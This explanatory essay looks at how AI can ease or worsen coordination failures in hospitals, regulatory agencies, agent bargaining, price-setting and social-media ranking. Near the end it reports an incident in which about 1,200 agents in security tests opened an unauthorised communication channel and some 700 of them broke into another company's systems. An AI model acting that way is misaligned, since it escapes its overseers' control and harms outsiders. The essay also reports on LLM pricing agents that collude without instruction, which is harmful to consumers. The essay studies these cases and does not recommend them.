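Farrell and Shalizi expect AI to solve some bureaucratic problems, worsen others and create new ones. For instance, the American armed services use different words for the same things, and language models are good at translating between their vocabularies. This could help the Navy and the Air Force plan together, but it could also help the Navy understand an expensive Air Force proposal well enough to turn Congress against it.

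### Ten hospital wards

Ercole (2026), in *Incentives, Equilibria, and the Limits of Healthcare AI*, gives a precise account of how an institution can take in a useful technology and go on behaving as before. Each ward in a hospital chooses either to expose its free beds to the rest of the hospital (E) or to buffer them, which means keeping them back (B). Ward i's payoff is

uᵢ = b − cᵢ

where b is what the ward gains when patients move through the hospital smoothly, and cᵢ is the ward's own workload and risk. Exposing beds costs a ward more than buffering, because new patients arrive. If all the other wards buffer, one ward that exposes its beds hardly improves the flow. So each ward buffers, and nobody gains by changing alone, which is what game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

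Ercole uses only symbols, but numbers make the comparison easier. Suppose there are ten wards, and each ward that exposes its beds adds 1 to every ward's payoff. Exposing subtracts 6 from a ward's own payoff, and buffering subtracts 2. If all ten buffer, each gets 0 − 2 = −2. If all ten expose, each gets 10 − 6 = 4. But a ward that exposes alone gets 1 − 6 = −5, and a ward that buffers while the other nine expose gets 9 − 2 = 7. This is the same trap the newspapers faced, with g = 4, h = 1 and n = 10.

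Ercole then considers three kinds of AI. The table shows what each would do for a ward when the other nine are buffering.

| | Payoff from exposing | Payoff from buffering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 − 6 = −5 | 0 − 2 = −2 | Buffer |
| AI saves 1 unit of effort either way | 1 − 5 = −4 | 0 − 1 = −1 | Buffer |
| AI detects buffering a quarter of the time; penalty 8 | −5 | −2 − 2 = −4 | Buffer |
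| AI detects buffering half the time; penalty 8 | −5 | −2 − 4 = −6 | Expose |
| Hospital promises staff worth 4 to any ward that exposes | 1 − 2 = −1 | −2 | Expose |

Software that drafts letters or takes notes belongs in the second row. It makes every ward better off by 1, but patients elsewhere in the hospital wait just as long for a bed. Ercole describes such gains as absorbed into the existing equilibrium.

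Software that improves information adds an expected penalty of pF to buffering, where p is the chance that somebody notices and acts, and F is the penalty. The ward's choice changes only if pF exceeds 3. Ercole treats p as fixed but warns that wards may learn to hide their buffering, which would lower p.

In the last row, the hospital takes over part of the risk. Once all ten wards expose their beds, each gets 10 − 2 = 8. The extra staff cost the hospital 40, so the total is 80 − 40 = 40, compared with −20 when every ward buffered. AI might help predict where staff will be needed, but the change depends on the hospital's promise to send them. Ercole notes that such systems are not yet common in healthcare.

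The conclusion that only a change in incentives can change the outcome is close to true by definition, since any tool that changes a ward's best choice has changed its incentives. Even a tool for saving effort can change that choice if it saves over 3 units more on exposing beds than on buffering. Ercole counts software that drafts discharge summaries as effort-saving, but a ward has to discharge patients to free its beds, so this software may well favour exposing them.

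The empirical claim is that most medical AI is too weak, or helps both choices too equally, to make a difference. Ercole cites trials in which AI improved individual clinics' work, and reviews that found no reliable improvement across whole health systems. These findings fit the model, but they would also be expected if hospitals had only just begun to use AI.

### Better decisions or better justifications

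Public agencies face a version of this problem that Caputo calls the "capability-accountability trap". An agency needs experts to regulate complicated industries, but their expertise makes its decisions hard for courts, Congress and the public to check. To make agencies easier to check, American law requires records, reasons and consultation, but these requirements have piled up until the procedures are hard to understand too. Changing one number, the limit on fine particles in the air, recently took the government three years, 700,000 comments and a 200-page explanation.

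Caputo thinks AI could solve this problem by making agencies *scrutable*, so that outsiders can follow the reasons for a decision and see who is responsible for it. Officials would use AI to work through claims and comments. Judges, legislators and the public would use it to search the same records and test the assumptions in them. Caputo would require agencies to keep a file on the purpose, testing and versions of each AI system, and to follow a formal procedure when an update effectively changes a rule. Courts would give more weight to decisions by agencies that had properly audited their systems.

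The economist James Broughel doubts that this would improve decisions. In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, a reply to a shorter essay by Caputo, Broughel (2026) objects that Caputo describes what agencies can produce but not what officials want. Officials who have already settled on a rule could use AI to write a more impressive case for it. Broughel argues that an agency's stated reasoning may therefore differ from how it actually reached its decision.

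The same technology could also damage the information agencies receive, including public comments. American agencies must invite comments before they make most rules, and a court may strike down a rule if the agency ignored a significant comment. When the Government Accountability Office surveyed 52 program offices, almost all reported that comments had led to at least some substantive change. A detailed comment used to take expertise and money to write, so officials could infer from one that the sender had something at stake and probably knew something useful.

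AI lets anyone easily write a comment that sounds expert. Broughel compares the result to the economist George Akerlof's account of the used-car market, in which buyers who cannot recognise a good car offer less for all of them, and owners of good cars stop selling. If officials discount every comment, people with real knowledge will stop commenting. Comments were already unreliable before generative AI, though. The New York Attorney General found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on the 2017 repeal of net neutrality rules were fabricated.

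In a note published with Broughel's essay, Caputo agrees that agencies need the right incentives and that legal reform is probably necessary. But he argues that Congress, courts and the public could create those incentives by using AI to oversee agencies directly.

In the terms of Ercole's game, Caputo expects AI to raise p, the chance that somebody notices a bad decision. Broughel's argument shows that F matters as much. If a court notices a bad rule but leaves it in place, the officials responsible lose nothing. Broughel is also right that a record written after the decision may conceal the real motive. Even so, the record has to contain claims that people can check, such as how many lives a rule would save, and easier checking should make false claims riskier. Neither writer has data on agencies that adopted AI in the way Caputo proposes. Welfare agencies did make mistakes with automated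 decisions, but mostly without the safeguards he has in mind.

### Absorbed or entrenched

Unchanged incentives are often taken to mean that AI will leave an institution as it was. They can equally leave it harder to reform.

Suppose the hospital's wards receive software that is good at finding reasons to keep beds free, such as a possible rush of patients at the weekend. The software raises the payoff from buffering by 1 and doesn't change the payoff from exposing beds. When the other wards buffer, a ward now gets −1 from buffering instead of −2, and still gets −5 from exposing. All ten wards still buffer, and patients wait just as long.

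The difference appears when the hospital tries to get wards to expose beds. Without AI, it had to compensate a ward by more than 3 units to make exposing beds the better choice. The software that saved effort equally left that threshold at 3, but the second software raised it to 4, so a promise of staff worth 4 is no longer enough. The first software was absorbed, while the second entrenched the old behaviour even though the hospital's rules and every ward's decision stayed the same.

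An agency could also either absorb AI's benefits or use AI in ways that make its decisions harder to challenge. If AI only helps officials finish their paperwork sooner, the agency absorbs the benefits. If it helps them produce a 2,000-page defence of a decision they would have made anyway, a claimant may need a much more expensive lawyer to challenge it.

A before-and-after comparison could not distinguish absorption from entrenchment, because waiting times and wrongful refusals stay flat in both cases. A researcher would need to introduce the same reform in offices with and without the software, preferably choosing the offices at random. If the promise of extra staff opened up as many beds in both groups, the institutions had absorbed the software, but if it opened up fewer in the offices with AI, the software had entrenched the problem. For an agency, researchers could take records written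 by staff and records written with AI, both containing the same known errors, give reviewers equal time with each, and count the errors they found.

The flood of British complaints is a less controlled test. Departments could use the complaints to find and change the rules and forms that cause the most trouble, and complaints should then fall because people have less to complain about. They could also buy software that answers complaints as fast as citizens can generate them. Farrell compares the appetite for technical fixes to Abelard Snazz, a comic-book consultant who answers complicated problems with even more complicated solutions. Complaints might fall with the software too, if people gave up, so the test would also have to include whether people with valid claims were getting what they were owed.

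## The argument that AI can help people coordinate

Neighbours, rival firms and people who share a road often have nobody above them who can change their incentives, as a hospital's management can for its wards. They have to bargain with one another to escape a bad arrangement. Several economists and policy researchers expect AI to make this bargaining much easier. If they are right, AI could end some coordination failures even while it makes others worse.

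### Why worthwhile deals fail

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that a polluter and its neighbours could settle their conflict privately if bargaining cost nothing. If clean air was worth more to the neighbours than polluting was to the polluter, some payment would leave both better off. Coase knew that real bargaining is expensive, because people have to find one another, negotiate terms and make sure that everyone keeps to them. Economists call these expenses *transaction costs*.

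Suppose a bakery's fan keeps 100 households awake. A quieter fan costs $2,000, and each household would pay up to $50 toward it, so it is worth $5,000 to them. But somebody has to knock on doors, hold meetings and collect the money. The deal isn't worth making if this takes up $40 worth of each household's time, but it is worth making if software can do the same work for $1 per household.

| | People bargain | Software bargains |
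|---|---|---|
| Value of quiet to 100 households | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Cost of the fan | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Cost of bargaining | $4,000 | $100 |
| Net gain | −$1,000 | $2,900 |

For n households that each value quiet at v, a fan that costs K and a bargaining cost of c per household, the deal is worth making if

c < v − K/n

which in this case means that bargaining must cost each household less than $30.

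The law matters more when bargaining is expensive. If the households had a legal right to quiet, the bakery would buy the $2,000 fan, because paying them to put up with the noise would cost $5,000. If the bakery has a right to make noise, the households must pay for the fan. When bargaining is free, the street becomes quiet in both cases, and the law decides only who pays. When bargaining costs $40 per household, the noise continues if the bakery has a right to make it.

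In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), Seb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, imagines everyone having a software agent that knows their preferences and bargains for them. A delivery lorry's agent would see a price for entering a street where a child has asthma, and would either pay the residents or take another route. If a neighbour in labour needed to reach the hospital, the residents' agents would waive the charge. Krier argues that governments now use blunt rules for such conflicts largely because nobody could negotiate so many small exceptions. The idea has some public funding. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, describes agents that would cheaply "mobilise, negotiate, and verify" on people's behalf.

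### Which costs agents could lower

Finding the right people is probably the obstacle to coordination that AI can most easily reduce. Krier suggests that if a factory proposed to increase its emissions, AI agents representing 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost instantly. *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economics chapter on AI agents in markets by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, points out that an agent can also collect and compare many more offers than a person has time for.

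Easier contact also creates problems, however. When applicants can send hundreds of tailored job applications, employers have more to read and find it harder to pick out good candidates. The applications also reveal less about who really wants the job. Broughel described the same problem with public comments. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond by making some actions harder again, for example by charging for each post.

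Haggling should also become easier, because an agent's time is not scarce in the way a person's is. An agent could start negotiating a summer rental 18 months early and keep dozens of conversations going at once. Firms might respond by making their prices harder to compare. Shahidi and colleagues note that many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, which mostly did not happen.

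Private information is harder to handle. Agents could help when people keep quiet only because asking a question would reveal something. For instance, a job applicant may not want to ask about maternity leave. If both sides agree beforehand that their agents will ask every legally permitted question, the applicant's agent can ask about maternity leave without revealing anything about the applicant.

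But people also hide information to improve their bargaining position. Suppose the bakery's neighbours agree to split the cost of the $2,000 fan in proportion to what each household says quiet is worth. A household that truthfully says $50 pays $20. If its agent says $10 instead, it pays about $4 and gets the same quiet. But if all 100 agents do this, the stated values total only $1,000, so nobody buys the fan, even though each agent served its household faithfully and bargaining cost almost nothing.

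The neighbours could instead agree to pay $20 each on condition that all 100 households accept. A household that wants quiet then gains nothing by lying, because its refusal would prevent the deal. But one sound sleeper can now block the deal or demand payment for agreeing. A majority vote would solve that problem, provided somebody has the authority to make the minority pay.

Krier proposes a bargaining club to deal with such holdouts. When a developer wants to build in a neighbourhood, each homeowner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software turns these figures into a single offer. Krier argues that honesty is the best strategy, because asking for too much risks losing the deal and everyone receives the same price anyway. But the owner with the highest minimum can gain by overstating it. Suppose that three owners would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000, and the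 developer would pay up to $40,000 each. A common price that satisfies all three has to be at least $30,000, so the third owner sets it and gains by asking for $38,000. Krier also proposes taxing people on the price they claim, which would discourage absurd claims but would need a tax authority.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and it is uncertain whether a trade is worthwhile, no voluntary procedure can guarantee that every worthwhile trade happens without an outside subsidy. The theorem also applies to AI agents, however fast they are, although they may lose fewer deals than people do.

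The remaining cost is enforcement. Krier suggests that agents could hold payments in escrow until software has checked that both sides kept their word, and could keep records of who broke past agreements. He still wants courts to handle companies that refuse to pay, and he concedes that no outside court can stop a government from breaking its own promises.

### How well agents bargain now

In December 2025, 69 employees of the AI company Anthropic let its Claude models buy and sell their belongings for them. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted, and the agents then negotiated without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods afterward. This is good evidence that agents can find trading partners and agree on prices, at least among colleagues who were each given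 $100 to spend.

Anthropic also ran simulated versions of the market in which some people had a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. A broken folding bicycle sold for $65 with the stronger model and $38 with the weaker one. The people with the weaker model didn't notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, the stronger model's deals averaged 4.05 and the weaker one's averaged 4.06.

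In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) tested harder bargaining, in which only the buyer knew how strong demand for a product was. Nine language models from three companies reached agreement in 98.9 percent of 9,840 negotiations with one another. They took about three rounds on average, compared with a theoretical benchmark of 1.25, and in the simulations this delay destroyed between 21 and 34 percent of the available value. Liang and Xu treat the penalty for delay as a stress test, so real agents that exchange offers in seconds could lose much less.

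AI agents can reach agreement often and still make bad deals. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that language models in a trading game accepted most offers. An agent that accepted every offer would always reach agreement, whatever the terms. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations, while the strongest models never did.

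AI has had less success at getting angry people to agree. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) studied 164 people who played a seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey, with a language model playing the buyer. Some disputes had an AI mediator, some had an untrained human one and the rest had none. Sellers expressed less negative emotion after the AI mediator's messages, but not after the human mediator's. Still, 47 percent of disputes with the AI mediator ended with somebody walking away, compared with 58 percent with the human and 54 percent with no mediator, and differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

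### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment in AI-assisted agreement. The researchers built a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Participants, usually in groups of five, privately wrote their opinions on a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each person would rank them. The system treated these predicted rankings as votes to choose the best drafts. The participants then ranked those drafts themselves and criticised the winner, and the system revised it.

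The experiments had 5,734 participants, all UK residents. In one experiment, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with those of a human mediator. The mediator was a randomly chosen group member who had some training and could earn a bonus. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time. This is a modest lead over amateurs, and professional mediators might have done better. The machine was clearly faster, taking seconds rather than the minutes people needed.

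The groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, and this gap grew by about eight percentage points. One person changing sides in a group of five moves it by 40 points, so the average effect is roughly one person changing sides in one of every five discussions. In a comparison experiment, 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and agreement did not change, so reading other people's views was not enough to increase it. An exploratory analysis found similar convergence when the human mediator's statement won, which suggests that the mediation mattered more than the AI.

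The mediator's statements reflected minority opinions, although a mediator that seeks approval might be expected to ignore them. Minority opinions had a weight of 29 percent in the first statements, exactly the minority's share of the group, and 36 percent in the revised ones. Tessler and colleagues also held an online assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent over the sessions, but opinion on Brexit did not change.

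One possible explanation for this result is that a mediator wins approval by being vague. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) measured vagueness by how much readers disagree about what a statement would allow in particular cases. They expected vaguer statements to attract broader support, but found no such relationship in data from two large public discussions.

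Other findings are less encouraging. *DeliberationBench* (2026) found no evidence that 4,088 conversations between individuals and language models narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans, although earlier deliberative polls, in which people discuss an issue with one another, had done so. Talking alone with a chatbot may therefore be a poor substitute for a mediated group discussion. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) also reports that, in a survey of 1,850 Germans, respondents were less willing to join a discussion if AI ran it.

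AI mediation is also untested at large scale. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) hope that AI could shorten processes like the American reform of kidney allocation, which consulted patients and doctors widely and took 20 years. A model can read thousands of opinions, but *Habermolt* (2026) points out that participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Its solution is to let AI representatives deliberate for them, which saves time but gives people less opportunity to change their own minds. Some social media feeds require less effort from people by promoting posts that users from different parties approve of.

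### What agreement does not show

People in the Habermas Machine experiments lost nothing by endorsing a statement, and they couldn't gain by endorsing it and then doing something else. Rivals in an incentive trap can gain that way. Even if all ten newspapers sincerely endorsed a statement against sensational headlines, each would still earn 2.5 more by going against it.

The farmers of Palanpur need only a believable promise from one another, and a mediator might provide it by quickly producing a plan that everyone publicly accepts. The Habermas Machine is therefore more promising for coordination failures like theirs, in which nobody gains by cheating.

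The newspapers would need a penalty as well. Suppose each paper puts down a deposit, which it loses if it is caught printing sensational headlines. As with the hospital wards, the expected penalty has to exceed the gain from cheating, here 2.5. The deposit must therefore exceed 5 if readers catch half of all violations, but 2.8 is enough if software catches nine in ten. AI could help a lot here, because headlines are public and software can read all of them. An agreement among AI developers to slow down would be harder to monitor, since much of their work is secret.

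Rivals also have reasons to mislead a mediator. Tessler and colleagues designed their system to combine rankings instead of strengths of feeling, partly because people could exaggerate their feelings to gain influence. Rankings prevent this, but a firm that expects to lose money from the agreement can still misreport what it wants. None of the participants had a comparable reason to lie about the voting age.

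### Coordination against other people

The main objection to the optimistic view is that easier coordination also helps groups that coordinate against everybody else. If five landlords agree to stop undercutting one another, they escape an incentive trap, but their tenants pay higher rents.

Krier could reply that lower bargaining costs matter most to large groups in which each member has little at stake. In the bakery example, saving $39 per household turns a bad deal into a good one. Five landlords who each stand to gain $100,000 would barely notice the saving, because they could already afford to negotiate. This is a good argument, but cartels were stopped by fear of prosecution and fear that a member would secretly cut prices, not by the cost of bargaining, and software can reduce both fears.

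In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had pricing programs learn by trial and error in a simulated market. Each program kept a score for every price it could charge, given recent prices, and adjusted the score according to the profits that followed. The programs consistently learned to charge more than competitive prices without communicating. When one cut its price, the others charged low prices for a while, then gradually returned to high ones.

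Suppose two petrol stations each earn $1,000 a day at a high price and $500 at a low one. A station that undercuts the other earns $1,500 a day until its rival reacts. If the rival matches the low price the next day and keeps it there for two days, the first station gains $500 on the first day and loses $1,000 over the next two. If the rival takes a week to notice, undercutting is very profitable. Software that checks prices every few minutes makes undercutting much less attractive, so prices can stay high even though the stations never agreed to keep them high.

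Real petrol stations seem to behave similarly. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They did not know which stations had bought it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. A station might adopt software because its local market was changing, which would distort a simple comparison. They therefore relied on adoption decisions made at brand headquarters, which depend less on conditions at any one station.

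In a 2020 working paper on the same market, Assad reported that adopting the software raised profit margins by 9 percent, but only for stations with competitors nearby. In places with exactly two stations, margins did not change if one adopted the software and rose by 28 percent if both did. If the software had just been better at judging what drivers would pay, stations without competitors should have gained too. This is some of the best evidence of amplification in any market, because the paper compares similar places with and without the software. It cannot show what the programs had learned or that anyone intended the result.

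Language models may make such behaviour easier to produce. The programs in the 2020 experiment needed long training in a simulated market, but a firm can just ask a language model to set its prices. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that pricing agents based on GPT-4 quickly settled on prices above the competitive level. The agents' instructions never mentioned collusion, but small changes in their wording greatly affected how high prices went. A manager could therefore raise prices across a market by telling an agent to think about long-term profit.

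### RealPage and the new pricing laws

Competition law is hard to apply to these cases because it mainly prohibits agreements. Two firms that independently watch each other and keep prices high have usually not broken American law. Their legal position is different if they share an adviser.

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and eight states sued it, alleging that competing landlords gave RealPage private data about their leases and that its software used the data to keep rents high. RealPage denied wrongdoing. Because landlords supplied the information, the software did not need to learn from scratch how their rivals behaved.

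Under a settlement the Justice Department proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using competitors' private data to recommend current rents, and would train its models only on private data at least 12 months old. The models would not be allowed to estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state. The company would also have to remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts, and accept a court-appointed monitor. The settlement included no fine or admission of guilt. In a separate case brought by renters, a group of landlords agreed in 2025 to pay more than $141 million.

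The rule about old data addresses the mechanism in the petrol station example, because a landlord cannot use last year's data to respond to this week's rent cut. But landlords also advertise many rents publicly, and software can still track those.

Some states have gone further. In October 2025 New York banned landlords from setting rents with software that gathers data from several owners and recommends what to charge. A California law that took effect in January 2026 applies to every industry. It prohibits using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coercing anyone into adopting a price that such an algorithm recommends. Both laws target software that competitors share, so firms whose separate programs each learned to keep prices high would probably not be covered.

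### Who gets to bargain

Whether AI favours broad coordination over narrow depends partly on who has good agents. Landlords already buy pricing software, while few tenants have anything comparable. Krier proposes publicly funded agents for people who cannot afford them, much as courts provide public defenders. Project Deal suggests that a basic agent might not be enough. People with the weaker model got worse prices without realising it, so they had no reason to ask for a better model.

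Who supplies the agent also matters. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish an agent that users bring with them from a "bowling-shoe" agent, which a platform lends to its visitors. The platform's agent may work better there, but it may also steer people toward whatever earns the platform most. A shopping site whose agents represented both buyers and sellers could lower the cost of every deal and keep most of the savings.

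Krier accepts that before people can bargain, somebody has to decide whether residents start with a right to clean air or a factory starts with a right to pollute it, and that this decision affects who becomes richer. A poor farmer may sell his right cheaply because he needs cash now, so a low price doesn't mean that clean air matters little to him. Krier would leave such decisions to existing law and democratic politics. That seems right, but it means AI agents cannot replace the institutions whose failures made private bargaining attractive.

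Agents may also coordinate for purposes that none of their owners chose. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's security tests found an unauthorised way to communicate. They shared discoveries and divided up the work, and about 700 of them took part in breaking into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Törnberg argues that the rules for such groups need to make identifiable people answerable for what the agents do and give those affected a way to challenge decisions.

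Even with fair rules and good agents, a deal can leave out people it harms. In Krier's example of the developer, the homeowners and the developer can both be satisfied while the people who would have rented the new flats have no part in the deal. Krier suggests that agents could organise these future tenants too, and that homeowners who block a building should compensate them for the loss. Software could estimate that loss and find many of the people who bear it. But homeowners who are content with their street have no reason to negotiate with future tenants unless a law requires it.

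## Whether engagement-ranked feeds amplify what users do not want

Social media allows a more direct test of amplification than rents or petrol prices do, because users of some platforms can turn off the recommendation algorithm while keeping the same account, friends and day's news. Researchers can compare the feeds with and without the algorithm to find out whether it shows people more of what they would rather not see. The experiment in which students would have paid to have TikTok switched off for everyone lacked this comparison. There is less evidence on whether seeing unwanted posts changes people's opinions.

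### How a feed is ranked

*Engagement ranking* orders posts by how likely a user is to click, reply, share or keep watching. Most major platforms use some version of it. X, which was Twitter until July 2023, was the first of them to publish its formula, as Narayanan noted that year in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*

Ranking starts with a pool of candidate posts. According to X's documentation, the pool combines posts from accounts the user follows with posts by strangers that a model finds across the platform. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog's walk-through of the code X released in August 2026, puts the pool at a few thousand posts, of which about 35 reach the user. For each post, a model makes about sixty predictions about the user, such as the chance that she will like it, reply to it, copy its link or block its author.

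The software then multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Here p is the chance of a reaction and w is the weight X gives that reaction. Blocking and reporting have negative weights. X then adjusts some scores, for example by taking a quarter off the score of a post by somebody the user doesn't follow, and puts the posts with the highest scores at the top.

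In the August code a like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5 and a copied link 20. Replies had a larger weight than likes partly because people reply much less often than they like, so the chance of a reply would otherwise hardly affect the score. The difference was greater in 2023. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reports that a like then counted half as much as a retweet and a reply 27 times as much as a retweet, so a reply was worth 54 likes. Facebook had also favoured comments since it changed its ranking in 2018.

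Suppose the top post in a woman's feed could be either a photograph of a friend's garden or a stranger's insult to the party she votes for. If asked, she would choose the photograph. She would probably like it but have little to say about it, while the insult sometimes provokes her into arguing.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if both weights are 1 | Score with weights of 0.5 and 5 |
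|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's garden | 20% | 1% | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Stranger's insult | 2% | 6% | 0.08 | 0.31 |

The garden post ranks first with equal weights, but the insulting post ranks first with X's weights, even after the deduction for posts from strangers lowers its score to 0.23. Before that deduction, the insulting post ranks first whenever a reply counts more than 3.6 times as much as a like, and an angry reply counts as much as a friendly one.

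The woman could protect herself by marking such posts "not interested", which has a large negative weight. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* gives it as −43.2 in August 2026. If the model predicted even a 0.5 percent chance that she would mark the insult this way, the insult's final score would drop to 0.07, well below the garden's. But if she is busy arguing, she may never press the button, and then the model has little evidence that she will.

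We cannot tell from the formula alone how often real feeds resemble this example. As Narayanan explained, the chances come from models that learned from users' private behaviour, and X cannot release those models or the data without violating people's privacy. Because outsiders can read the formula's weights but cannot run the system, they have to collect what it shows to actual users to learn what it selects.

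### The same user with and without the algorithm

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's algorithmic feed with a chronological one for 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person. At the same moment, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, which a chronological feed would have shown. Participants read the two sets mixed together in random order and answered questions about every tweet.

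Readers judged that 62 percent of the political tweets the algorithm selected expressed anger, compared with 52 percent of those in the chronological feed. They judged that 46 percent expressed hostility toward the other political side, compared with 38 percent in the chronological feed. The pattern was the same when a language model judged the tweets.

The algorithm's selection of tweets also affected how participants felt just after reading them. It made them feel worse about the other side and slightly better about their own. Milli and colleagues had expected the selection to leave readers happier and less angry, because platforms test their algorithms and keep the versions that bring users back. Readers did report more happiness, but they also reported more anger, sadness and anxiety, the other three emotions in the survey.

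More than three quarters of the participants leaned left, so the sample was not typical of the country. But the algorithm also increased partisanship and hostility in right-leaning users' feeds and made those users feel worse about the other side.

Some users may want an angrier feed. A reader may follow a columnist for his angriest columns but have no way of telling Twitter so, and an algorithm that picks out those columns helps her. Milli and colleagues therefore also asked participants, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it. Across all tweets, participants preferred the algorithm's choices to the chronological feed's by a very small margin, 0.06 standard deviations. But they valued the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations less than the chronological feed's political tweets.

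In this audit, engagement ranking showed people political posts they did not want, but they slightly preferred the ranked feed overall. The small size of that preference is surprising because Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it. The company therefore gained attention, while its users reported hardly any extra value.

Survey answers may not reflect what people want, since somebody who says she wants fewer quarrels may enjoy them, or may be giving the answer that sounds better. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults, found that participants clearly distinguished posts that attract engagement from posts that an ideal feed would put first. Their awareness of the gap makes simple self-deception less likely, but it doesn't prove that the considered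 answer is the true preference and the click a mistake. A platform that counts only clicks and replies nevertheless treats them as the true preference.

### What ranking by stated preference would do

If engagement is a poor proxy, an obvious remedy is to rank posts by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues tried this on their own data. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if not, and built a new feed from the ten highest-scoring tweets.

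The feed ranked by users' stated preferences contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement-ranked feed. However, nearly all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side. Users saw fewer attacks on their own party but about as many on the opposing one. Ranking by stated preference could therefore reinforce echo chambers, in which people mostly hear from those who already agree with them.

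Tweets from the other political side made up 16 percent of the political tweets that Twitter's algorithm selected, compared with 11 percent in the chronological feed. Engagement ranking therefore seems to bring people into more contact with their opponents, though often with opponents at their most irritating. This evidence does not fit the common complaint that such ranking seals people off from opposing views.

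The researchers also tested a compromise that broke ties between equally scored tweets in favour of those without hostility toward the other side. Ties were common because there were only three possible answers. The resulting feed satisfied people's stated preferences just as well, with much less divisive content and no stronger echo chamber. This is promising, but each user's feed came from a pool of only about twenty tweets, half of which the engagement algorithm had picked. A platform could choose from thousands, including polite posts by political opponents that never reached this pool.

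### Values and angry replies

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared people's feeds with what they care about in general. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 active American users of X, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Each person completed a standard psychological survey of 19 values, such as tolerance, dominance and humility. A browser extension collected posts from the person's "Following" feed and from "For You", which X's algorithm compiles. The researchers then measured which of those values each post expressed.

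People followed accounts whose posts matched their values, but the less a user cared about the values in a post, the more likely the algorithm was to amplify it. In an article for the technology magazine Stuff, the researchers report that the algorithm gave the biggest boost to posts that expressed respect for tradition, obedience to rules or concern for a safe society. An earlier study, *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), let people re-rank their feeds by values they chose. It found no correlation between their rankings and X's, which is a milder mismatch than the negative relationship described above.

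Epstein and colleagues trace the mismatch to replies. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), people mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but often replied to things that did not. Replies were the least common of these reactions, at only 6.8 percent of interactions, but the algorithm weighted them most heavily, so a few arguments could still have a large effect on what it showed next. Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* is too broad in describing users as more likely to engage with content they disagree with, because the pattern appeared in replies and not in likes or reposts.

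The mismatch was larger for Democrats. They replied more to posts that conflicted with their values, and the algorithm responded by showing them more such posts, which gave them more to reply to. Epstein suggested that Democrats may be more inclined to argue, or that X may have more right-wing content for them to argue with.

The second possibility weakens the case for a feedback loop. An algorithm that gave everybody more posts about tradition would look misaligned with the values of people who care little about tradition, even if it had learned nothing from their replies. The study was observational, so it cannot separate these explanations. An experiment could separate them by randomly lowering the weight given to replies for some users and checking whether their feeds moved closer to their values.

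Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded to the study by saying that the company knew angry replies were causing people to see more rage bait, and that the reply predictor was the largest contributor. This strongly supports the mechanism, since a company has little reason to invent it. Bier added that the problem was out of date, saying that in July 2026 X had given the reply predictor a fifteenfold boost for friends' posts, which cut rage bait by an order of magnitude.

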